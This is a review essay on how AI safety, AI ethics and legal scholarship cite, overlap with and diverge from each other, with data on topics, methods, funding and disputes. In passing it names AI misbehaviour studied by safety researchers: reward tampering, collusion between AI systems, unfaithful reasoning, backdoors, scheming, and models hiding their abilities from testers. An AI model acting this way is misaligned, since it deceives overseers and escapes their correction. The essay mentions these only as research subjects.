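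The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law was first held in 2019. Feigenbaum and Weitzner explain that the "and" in its name means the intersection of the two fields, so a paper that only applies computing to law, or only applies legal analysis to a technology, belongs elsewhere. They give ten examples of suitable papers, including *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Barocas and Selbst. None of the ten appeared at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied.

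Close contact between the fields can expose errors in legal guidance. European data protection law says that anonymous data must not allow anyone to "single out" a person. An EU advisory body had said that k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from several others, removed this risk. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim defined "singling out" mathematically and proved that k-anonymous data may still allow it.

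This symposium's call for papers requires authors to engage with the literature of both law and computer science, so a citation count there would be weak evidence of how often the two fields cite each other in general.

### Computer scientists citing law

The only direct count concerns explainable AI, research on making the workings of AI systems understandable. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers and sorted them by discipline, using field labels from the Semantic Scholar database. Of the citations from computer science papers to law, 44.4% went to "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article co-written by computer scientists and lawyers. Jacovi does not give the total, but the percentages fit 54 citations, 24 of them to that article. Citations to law were more concentrated on a few works than citations to any other field, though the small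 total would partly explain that.

Some of the 54 citations were not to legal scholarship. Four went to a paper called "Stability", which is probably a statistics article. Two went to a record titled only *University of Chicago Law Review*, and two to an article about HYPO, an early program from the older AI-and-law field that generated arguments from precedents.

The count also misses some citations to law because of how the database labels papers. It files "The Right to Explanation, Explained", by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, under economics. The percentages suggest that about 123 citations to this paper came from outside economics, many of them no doubt from legal scholars. If even half came from computer science papers on explainable AI, the count of citations to law would more than double. The database also files an article on the same right, by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman,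 under mathematics.

Both papers concern a disputed reading of the GDPR, the EU's 2016 privacy regulation. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes the dispute. Goodman and Flaxman argue that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, and one of the regulation's introductory paragraphs mentions such a right. On a stricter reading, which relies on the numbered articles alone, people have only a right to be told how the system works in general. A computer scientist who cites only Goodman and Flaxman has therefore engaged with the law but presented one side of the argument.

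Researchers have seldom asked lawyers to judge the technical work. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed the output of current explanation methods against the GDPR. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied. The scholars' opinions depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which most technical tests of explanations do not measure.

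### Legal scholars citing computer science

The closest figure for how often legal scholars cite computer science covers every discipline. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) estimates that almost 75% of papers that use AI cite at least one work of computer science, compared with under 30% of papers that do not use it. An article arguing that a law should cover chatbots would normally be in the second group, because it discusses AI without using it. The true rate for AI law could still be well above 30%, because these articles have more reason to cite computer science than the average paper without AI, and legal articles have many citations, only one of which needs to be to computer science.

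Legal scholars do not always cite each other either. Rosca and colleagues used their topics to score how similar the articles were, and a legal expert then examined 25 pairs. Some of the most similar pairs had no citation between them where the expert expected one. In a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the creators of the corpus called the field's growth "literature inflation" and warned that authors may repeat earlier work without knowing it. If legal scholars overlook closely related articles in their own journals, a missing citation to computer science is weak evidence that they chose to ignore that field.

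### Disparate impact in court and in code

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that fairness researchers often use legal terms to motivate their work without understanding them deeply. "Disparate impact" is the clearest example. In American employment law, a hiring practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In 1978, federal regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

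In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a test for datasets and algorithms. A dataset has disparate impact if

Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues argue that this formula is neither the law nor an accurate version of the regulators' rule.

| | Employment law | The fairness metric |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | The group with the highest rate, under the four-fifths rule | The majority group |
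| Relevant population | A matter for argument in each case | Whoever is in the dataset |
| Statistical evidence | Courts give more weight to significance tests | A fixed threshold of 0.8 |
| Defence | The employer may show a business need | None |

The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from the majority group, 60% from a second group and 45% from a third. The regulators' rule compares 45% with 60%, a ratio of 0.75, and flags the employer. The metric compares 45% with 50%, a ratio of 0.90, and does not flag it. A fixed threshold also works poorly with small numbers. A firm that hires three of ten women and four of ten men has a ratio of 0.75, although the difference is one person.

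A simple ratio can still be useful for screening, and regulators use theirs that way. The criticism is strongest where software presents the ratio as a legal finding. Watkins and colleagues found that popular fairness toolkits have built in the four-fifths rule.

Lawyers and fairness researchers cite different sources for the term "disparate impact". Lawyers cite the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the court decisions that interpret it, which are not papers. Fairness researchers can cite Feldman and colleagues for the definition without citing any legal source. A citation network would then show two separate groups, while a comparison of vocabularies would show a shared interest. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* may connect the two groups, but it is unknown how many of the papers that use the metric cite it or any other legal work.

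### What a count would require

Nobody appears to have published any of the six cross-citation ratios between law and the safety, ethics and security literatures, counting each direction separately. Jacovi's count does not supply one, because it covers explainable AI, which does not fit neatly into any of those three literatures. There are also no yearly figures, so it is unclear whether fairness research and legal scholarship have moved apart.

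Researchers could adapt the method of *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) for the computer science side. The paper used a program to extract 50,050 references from the running text of 2,031 papers that apply language technology to social questions. The program noted the section in which each reference appeared and looked up the field of the cited work. About 41% of the references, or ten per paper, were to work outside computer science and linguistics.

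The method would need two changes to work for law. It takes most of its field labels from the Semantic Scholar database, which filed two articles on the right to explanation under economics and mathematics. A study of law should label works by the journal that published them and check the most-cited ones by hand. It would also need software that can extract citations from footnotes, since legal articles have no standard sections and usually no reference list. A few hundred articles from *Computer Law & Security Review* and the main American technology law journals would be enough for a first estimate of how often legal scholars cite AI research, and which of the other three literatures they cite.

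## Are the research agendas converging?

Safety and ethics papers overlap in subject and have probably become more similar in subject since 2018, mainly because safety researchers have changed what they work on. Their methods have less in common. Their standards of evidence differ widely, and nothing yet suggests that these are converging. These findings come from the text of the papers, so they don't depend on whether researchers cite one another or work together.

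### Distinctive words

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of their safety and ethics papers in several ways, starting with the words that set each group apart. A simple ratio of frequencies is unreliable for rare words, so they used a measure that divides the ratio's logarithm by its standard error:

z = log(oₑ / oₛ) / √(1/yₑ + 1/yₛ)

Here yₑ and yₛ are the numbers of times a word appears in the ethics and safety abstracts, and oₑ and oₛ are the odds that a randomly chosen word from each set is that word. The method adds a small constant to every count so that the formula still works for a word missing from one set. Suppose one word appears 300 times in the ethics abstracts and 10 times in an equally long set of safety abstracts, while another appears 30 times in ethics and once in safety. Both are 30 times as common in ethics, but their scores are about 10.6 and 3.3,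 because the second ratio depends on a single appearance in the safety abstracts.

By this measure, the words most typical of ethics papers are about bias, fairness and harm to people, while those most typical of safety papers are about adversarial attacks, robustness and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Words that appear almost exclusively in ethics papers include terms for injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge or change a decision. Those that appear almost exclusively in safety papers include terms for catastrophe, software bugs, hidden backdoors and techniques for examining neural networks.

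Any two sets of papers have distinctive words, even if their fields are close. A list of those words pooled across all years also can't show whether the fields are converging or diverging.

### Similarity by year

To look for change over time, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used SentenceBERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

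cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two papers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the papers) is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each year, the researchers calculated the average similarity across all pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper, and it rose over time. To see which field was moving, they also compared each year's papers with the other field's average embedding over all years. Safety papers had become more like the average ethics paper, but the researchers found no matching movement of ethics papers towards safety.

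This is the most direct evidence of convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat it cautiously. They moved the result from the main text to an appendix when they revised the study. They warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would make almost any two fields look more similar. Another possible cause is that researchers in both fields now write about chatbots.

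Either cause would probably move ethics papers towards safety as well, so the one-sided movement suggests that safety research itself has changed. Silva and Oduro found a similar pattern with different papers and a different method. Research on attacking, testing or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are rough because they are based on only 34 safety papers. The shift matters here because a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing abuse is closer to ethics than a theorem about ideal agents is. Ethics hardly changed, with fairness at about 40% of papers and privacy at about 22%.

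Average similarity can rise because the mix of papers changes, even if individual papers are no more alike than before. Suppose that 20% of safety papers are about governance, with a similarity of 0.5 to ethics papers, and the other 80% are technical, with a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.18. If governance papers grow to 30%, the average rises to 0.22, although neither kind of paper has become more similar to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of their safety papers from a list of organisations that includes policy groups, so a change in which groups were publishing could have raised the average in this way.

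A comparison with an outside field would help show whether the agendas are converging. If safety papers had also become more similar to papers on computer vision, for example, the likely cause would be a change in writing style or a general shift to language models. If they had become more similar only to ethics papers, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

### Shared problems, different questions

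Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also listed 60 risks and 79 remedies studied in ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies studied in safety. One of them then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists combined. They counted a paper as overlap if it received a label from the other field's lists.

Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks (standard tests of a system's abilities), weak governance, undisclosed training data, misuse, and distribution shift (when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data). Their shared remedies include learning what people value, auditing systems, and explaining the systems' decisions.

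The two sets of papers are almost the same size, so their counts for each label are roughly comparable and show how evenly the fields share some of these subjects.

| Subject | Ethics label (papers) | Safety label (papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining models | Missing or unusable explanations (152) | Lack of interpretability (132) |
| Auditing | External and internal audits (153) | Risk assessments and audits (150) |
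| Human values | Finding out people's preferences and values (114) | Modelling rewards and inferring human values (122) |
| Benchmarks | Unreliable benchmarks (46) | Inflated benchmarks and irreproducible results (123) |
| Distribution shift | Loss of fairness when data change (31) | Shifts in data distribution (119) |
| Misuse | Jailbreaks and cyberattacks (7) | Jailbreaks (82) |

Safety and ethics researchers give about equal attention to explanation, auditing and human values, but safety researchers do most of the work on misuse. The two fields can also study the same subject with different aims. Ethics researchers mostly discuss governance as a way to decide who is liable for harm, while safety researchers mostly discuss it as a way to keep a system reliable throughout its life.

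Two papers in the corpus object to scores that people take to measure more than they do, but the papers have different concerns. *The Misuse of AUC*, presented at FAccT in 2023, criticises a popular score for predictive systems. For a system that predicts loan defaults, AUC is the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. The paper argues that this number hides decisions that belong to policymakers, such as where to set the cut-off, and gives no information about how errors fall on protected groups. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. The two often rose together, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. *The Misuse of AUC* is concerned with who should make the decisions, and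 *Safetywashing* with whether safety is distinct from capability.

The overlap counts have weaknesses. The two lists contain near-duplicate labels, such as one each for jailbreaks, so an ethics paper on jailbreaks could count as overlap merely because the labeller chose the safety version. One person's judgement decided every label, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the most frequent overlaps without estimating how many would arise by chance. The counts are good evidence that the fields share subjects, but because they pool all years, they don't show whether the fields share more than they used to.

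Large parts of AI ethics and AI safety research have no counterpart in the other field. Ethics papers are almost alone in covering environmental inequality, the management of workers by algorithm, recourse and data collected without consent. Safety papers are almost alone in covering agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

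Shared vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether the agendas are converging, because researchers use "alignment" in different senses. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 in research on keeping advanced future systems under control, according to Jha and colleagues, and spread from there. Ethics-minded researchers now write about "thick" and "decolonial" alignment. They often apply the word to a system together with the institutions and people around it, whereas researchers worried about an AI takeover apply it to the AI's own goals.

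### Methods

AI ethics and safety researchers have adopted some of the same tools. Ethics researchers use autoencoders, programs that compress a model's internal activity into simpler features, to look for bias in what the model has learned, while safety researchers use them to find concepts that a person can interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labeled 78 ethics papers as using this kind of inspection of a model's internals. Researchers in both fields also use machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model.

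Ethics and safety research on human values has a common goal but fewer shared techniques. Ethics researchers may hold workshops with affected people or survey several cultures, while safety researchers more often train a model on people's ratings or infer people's goals from their behavior. Designing systems together with the people they affect is one of the most common methods in the ethics corpus, with 290 papers, but is almost absent from the safety corpus. The closest safety label, collecting requirements from stakeholders, covers 29 papers.

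The gap is clearest in work on robustness. None of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 59 bridging papers covers it, though about 12 would if they took it up as often as disengaged papers do. Yet 28 papers in the ethics corpus are labelled as dealing with resistance to attacks, so ethics researchers do work on robustness. It is probably missing from the bridging papers because a technical paper can borrow a method from the other field without discussing that field, which would not count as engagement.

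Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's codes imply that about 88 of the 163 papers that engage with the other field discuss safety evaluations and benchmarks, more than discuss bias or catastrophic risk. Many discuss what would justify a claim that a system is safe. Doubt about existing tests may be the fields' strongest point of agreement on method, but the 163 papers make up less than 5% of the corpus.

### Standards of evidence

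Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and kinds of evidence in each abstract. A paper can have several, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
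| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, but ethics papers are about ten times as likely as safety papers to study people and six times as likely to draw on systems in use.

Silva and Oduro found about nine safety papers that audited a system. This seems to contradict Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found about as much auditing in safety as in ethics. But Silva and Oduro counted only main-track conference papers, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included reports from companies and policy institutes and counted risk assessments as safety work. Safety researchers may therefore do more auditing than they publish at conferences, or they may use "audit" to mean something else.

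Silva and Oduro do not break these figures down by year, so it is unclear from them whether the gap is shrinking. They do compare periods on a related measure, the share of papers whose abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups. Across all years, that share is 11.3% for safety papers and 77.8% for ethics papers. For safety papers, it was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025.

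The wide gap follows partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics is expected. They also did not count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" by itself as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even if its author had mass death in mind.

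The trend depends less on these choices, because the same rules applied throughout, but the early figure is imprecise. It represents about 17 of 160 papers, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 16%, so a moderate rise or fall would have gone unnoticed. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers, and interpretability's share of safety research fell over the period. If each topic had kept the same rate, the overall share of safety papers mentioning harm should have risen. It stayed flat, which is weak evidence that safety papers on a given topic became no more likely to mention harm, and perhaps less likely.

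The vocabulary of the abstracts shows a similar pattern. Ethics abstracts usually name the people affected or the injustice, with words such as "groups" and "unfair", while safety abstracts usually name what the model does, with words such as "attacks" and "outputs". Of the safety papers, 8.8% describe the harm in ethics terms, including 3.5% that use both vocabularies. Another 37% describe no harm. Silva and Oduro treat the vocabulary measure as independent of their division into fields, but the instructions to the language model included each paper's field, which could have influenced its answers.

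### Race

Silva and Oduro tested whether the growth of safety research had brought any attention to harms against Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample mention race, compared with 442 of the 4,226 ethics papers. Six of the eight mention it only as a property of a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought in an argument about controlling advanced AI. No safety abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities.

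The count of eight also follows partly from the definitions, since the rules assign most studies of social bias in language models to ethics. The count depends on Silva and Oduro's labels because it covers only papers they had already labelled as safety, although they list it among the measures that do not depend on those labels. The abstracts may also leave out discussions of race that appear later in a paper.

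Other results are harder to explain by differences in definition. Silva and Oduro's category for evaluating harmful and untrustworthy behaviour explicitly includes biased outputs, yet none of its 91 safety papers makes race a substantial topic. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, they found only three that describe the racial harm in safety terms. Some of the 254 study harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that can work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter with this flaw fails by the standards of both fields, but the researchers who documented such failures presented them as ethics problems.

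There is no sign of convergence on race-focused research, which did not spread as safety research grew. It made up 5–7% of ethics papers every year, and 55% of it appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers studied.

### Joint conferences and "sociotechnical safety"

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the fields together at one conference. Roytburg and Miller, who published their co-authorship study in its 2026 proceedings, describe the IASEAI community as deliberately placed where safety, ethics and alignment meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as an example of a "hybrid" community that could combine technical skill with knowledge of society.

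A joint conference shows that organisers want the fields to meet, but not that their research is converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of events where each side has its own sessions and nobody discusses how the work fits together. AIES is a precedent. In 2018, its first year, it accepted a technical paper on making reward-seeking agents less greedy, but very few of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied appeared there or at the other two ethics conferences.

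A researcher could test whether IASEAI is bringing the two fields together by counting how many of its papers cite both literatures and checking whether its presenters later co-author with someone from the other field. The paper by Roytburg and Miller begins on page 650 of the proceedings and is 14 pages long. If that length is typical, the volume has at least about 45 papers, enough for a first count, which nobody appears to have made.

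Jha and colleagues recommend moving partly in the opposite direction, with separate reviewers and conferences for each meaning of alignment. Someone who studies takeover risks may be a poor judge of a paper on social inequality, and vice versa. Specialist reviewers make sense because expertise matters most in reviewing, but separate conferences would make it harder to notice when two groups are working on the same problem. A shared conference with specialist reviewers would mostly avoid this.

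"Sociotechnical safety" is an attempt to join the agendas. Its advocates hold that a system's safety depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on the model. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for this approach in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 *Science* editorial. The same year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating generative AI at three levels: what the model can do, how people interact with it and what it does to society. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because they found it unclear what the term covers or how it differs from existing safety work.

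If safety research were adopting Weidinger and colleagues' approach, more safety papers would include evidence from its second and third levels, such as studies of users or of systems in use. Of the conference papers Silva and Oduro examined, only about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Journals and company reports may contain more such evidence.

Some of the best examples of convergence come from outside the safety field. Silva and Oduro found one race-focused paper that both describes racial harm in safety terms and names Black communities. *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), a FAccT paper by Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, uses the history of community campaigns for road and driver safety to argue for a broader idea of AI safety.

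## Why did the literatures separate, and does it do harm?

Writers usually blame the gap between safety and ethics on disagreement over which harms matter most, separate funding, separate venues and training, or the specialisation that happens in any fast-growing field. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against one another, but each predicts something different about the papers, so existing data can make some of them less likely.

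### Disagreement over priorities

Roytburg and Miller suspect that two arguments contributed to the separation. Critics of safety research say it diverts talent, money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research say its recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusion, are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data can't show whether either argument discouraged anyone from collaborating.

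The quarrel between safety and ethics researchers was probably not the main cause of the separation. If it were, many papers in each field should argue with the other, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 32 that did among more than 3,500. The public argument became heated in 2022 and 2023, years after ethics researchers had founded their own conferences and safety researchers their own institutes. Security researchers also publish much of their AI work at their own conferences, though they have had no comparable feud over priorities.

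The quarrel may still have an effect that these data can't show. A student who thinks talk of extinction is hype may go into ethics and never mention safety again, and the data would show that student's papers only as "disengaged".

### Funding

Safety and ethics researchers rely on different donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on "transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of the focus on superintelligence, puts the foundation's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported well-known ethics organisations, including Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They gave three such organisations about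 $6.8 million between 2019 and 2023. That is only part of ethics funding, but the difference in scale helps explain the critics' resentment.

Whether donors explain the gap depends partly on how many safety papers they funded. The study that classified papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total, and the next two philanthropic funders in ten and eight. The share of safety papers with a link to any listed organisation, programme or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so about 85% of the growth came from papers without such a link.

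Even if the search had missed half of these links, more than two thirds of the 2026 papers would still have no connection to the network. A bigger limitation is that the count covers only conference papers, and the donors' influence is probably greater in the forum posts and reports it leaves out.

Donors are therefore unlikely to be the direct reason why most safety papers ignore ethics. They could be an indirect one, since they funded many of the groups that chose the field's early problems and vocabulary, which other researchers then took up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think money may be one of the main causes of the open hostility between the fields, but they did not study it. Researchers could test the donors' influence by comparing how often safety papers on the same topic cite ethics, with and without a link to these donors. Nobody seems to have counted the funders of ethics papers in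 the same way.

### Venues, training and specialisation

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) records that safety researchers then met only in workshops and panels at general AI conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in machine learning venues. Transformer reports that they usually said everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

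Separate venues can't fully explain the split. Most papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus come from general conferences where both groups publish, yet their authors still strongly preferred co-authors from their own side.

Researchers' academic training may do more to separate the literatures than where they publish or present. A sociologist and a machine learning engineer can attend the same conference without sharing any methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes from the fields' parent disciplines rather than a disagreement about values. Comparing researchers' degrees would be a start, but no study appears to have done it.

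Specialisation best explains the most common pattern in the data, which is that papers in one field do not discuss the other. Safety research has grown so fast that a safety researcher has plenty to read without leaving the field. Papers in computer vision and language processing also cite each other much less than chance would predict, although the two fields are not generally described as being in conflict.

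Specialisation explains other findings less well, such as why safety researchers who test models for biased outputs almost never study race. I think specialisation and training account for most of the separation between the two literatures, while the quarrel and the donors had more influence on the tone between them and on who went into which field.

### The critics' case

Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the effective altruism movement was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the argument to the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They trace this effort to seven ideologies they call TESCREAL, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace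 those ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their conclusion that people building AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs explains anything. The history of an idea also can't settle whether it is true, so machines might be dangerous even if the first people to worry about them had objectionable views. But the history does matter to whether one small group should decide what everybody else worries about.

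A dispute in March 2023 was more directly about priorities. An open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and its first footnote cited the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors objected that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds that the harms follow from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign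 citing their research*. A citation count that included the letter would record a link from safety to ethics, even though the cited authors had rejected the letter.

I think the critics' best argument is in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on fast.ai that argues there is little reason to trust society with future AI risks if it will not do the hard work of dealing with the ones it already has. This argument works even for a reader who takes extinction seriously, because it concerns the order in which people learn to govern a technology.

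Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, make a narrower complaint. They do not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI, but think safety researchers' mainly technical agenda cannot deal with them. They also note that major companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that handled harm from current products.

### The safety researchers' case

Safety researchers reply partly with an argument about scale. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument rests on multiplying probability by loss. A 1% chance that AI would kill everyone now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. But nobody can measure that probability, and if guesses are allowed, almost any imagined catastrophe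 with a large enough loss would come first.

Other safety researchers deny that people have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), a *Time* article, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students working on AI safety, argue that both deserve attention and that fixing present problems could help to prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems could worsen known threats to humanity, even without superintelligence. It leaves out most ways AI might reduce those threats, so it does not show whether the net effect is good or bad.

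Some critics use the same link to reach the opposite conclusion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends concentrating on present concerns, partly because this would also help against longer-term existential risks. Many people on both sides therefore agree that the risks are connected, but differ over whether work on present harms is enough. Independent audits would help with both a biased hiring program and a model that hides its abilities from testers, but it is much harder to see how fixing the hiring program would make the model easier to control.

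### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. The argument holds that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, gives technology executives a prominent public role, and lets companies steer debate towards the future. Each effect supports the argument only if it happens, talk of existential risk causes it, and it draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. They doubt other steps, noting for example that companies are very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

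*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts. Funding may involve more of a trade-off than worry does, because the same money cannot be spent twice.

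Evidence about institutions is thinner. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, issued a few months after the extinction statement, covered civil rights and lost jobs as well as biological threats. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. These cases are evidence against a sudden loss of support for work on present harms, but they can't show how much support that work would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

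The clearest case of a public body setting ethics aside is the British AI Security Institute's decision not to focus on bias. The government gave national security and crime as its reasons, so it is hard to attribute the decision to safety researchers' fears of extinction.

### What has separation cost?

Reinvention is the harm people mention most. The best example so far concerns mechanistic interpretability, which studies how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in natural language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers trained in the safety community "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they pay little attention to academic venues. These researchers have a stake in who gets credit, and Transformer names no specific method. Their complaint also concerns a gap within technical research. I found no documented case of safety researchers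 reinventing an ethics method, or the reverse. Documenting one would require two methods that do the same thing, a date for each, and evidence that the later paper does not cite the earlier one.

The evidence of harm is better for the split between computer science and law, where the fairness metric based on the four-fifths rule differs from employment law. An employment lawyer reviewing the metric would probably have caught the differences.

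Transformer also argues that insularity weakens review. Safety researchers who post their work on forums get fast, detailed comments, but mostly from people who share their assumptions. Some researchers worry that studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, may repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago. A small, overlapping group wrote most of these studies, they note, and people who fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. This risk is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how many errors have occurred. Conference review has problems too, as overworked reviewers increasingly delegate the work to chatbots.

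Roytburg and Miller claim that each community gives governments incomplete advice. For example, they say the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* neglects bias and fairness, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics ignores catastrophic risk. They did not measure the contents of either document. The first example is weak because the report has a section on bias, and its contributors include Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji, who is known for work on auditing AI systems and has criticised the focus on distant risks.

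Laws and policies use "safety" in different senses. Tech Policy Press compares the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which includes discrimination under safety, with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant mainly to prevent mass casualties and very costly damage. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. But legislators often write narrow bills on purpose, so the difference may not come from a gap between academic fields.

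The most practical harm may be that safeguards work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic text can bias a language model against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both private and robust to attack is harder than achieving either alone. A team that knows only one literature could easily fix one problem and worsen another.

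### What separation may protect

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more contact but accept that merging the communities might be undesirable. Researchers who work apart can pursue different ideas without having to compromise. They can also avoid a divisive argument, keep to concrete goals, and protect their funding from political disputes. Confrontation can also be useful because it forces people to defend their choice of evidence.

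Transformer's account of groupthink supports the case for keeping ethics independent. If a close-knit safety community is prone to shared mistakes, outside critics who do not depend on its donors are valuable. Merging ethics into the same institutions could remove those critics.

Independent agreement is also better evidence than agreement within one group. For example, both fields have doubts about existing tests. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues found that many benchmarks never clearly define what they claim to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence might be detecting the word "not". These two papers belong to the small minority that engage with the other field, so they may not be fully independent. Nobody has measured the benefits of separation any better than its costs.

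### Do the proposed remedies fit the causes?

Roytburg and Miller propose tests that cover both fields' concerns, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks while treating different groups fairly. Such tests would help most where safeguards conflict. They should report the two results separately, since a single score could hide a failure on one behind a strong result on the other.

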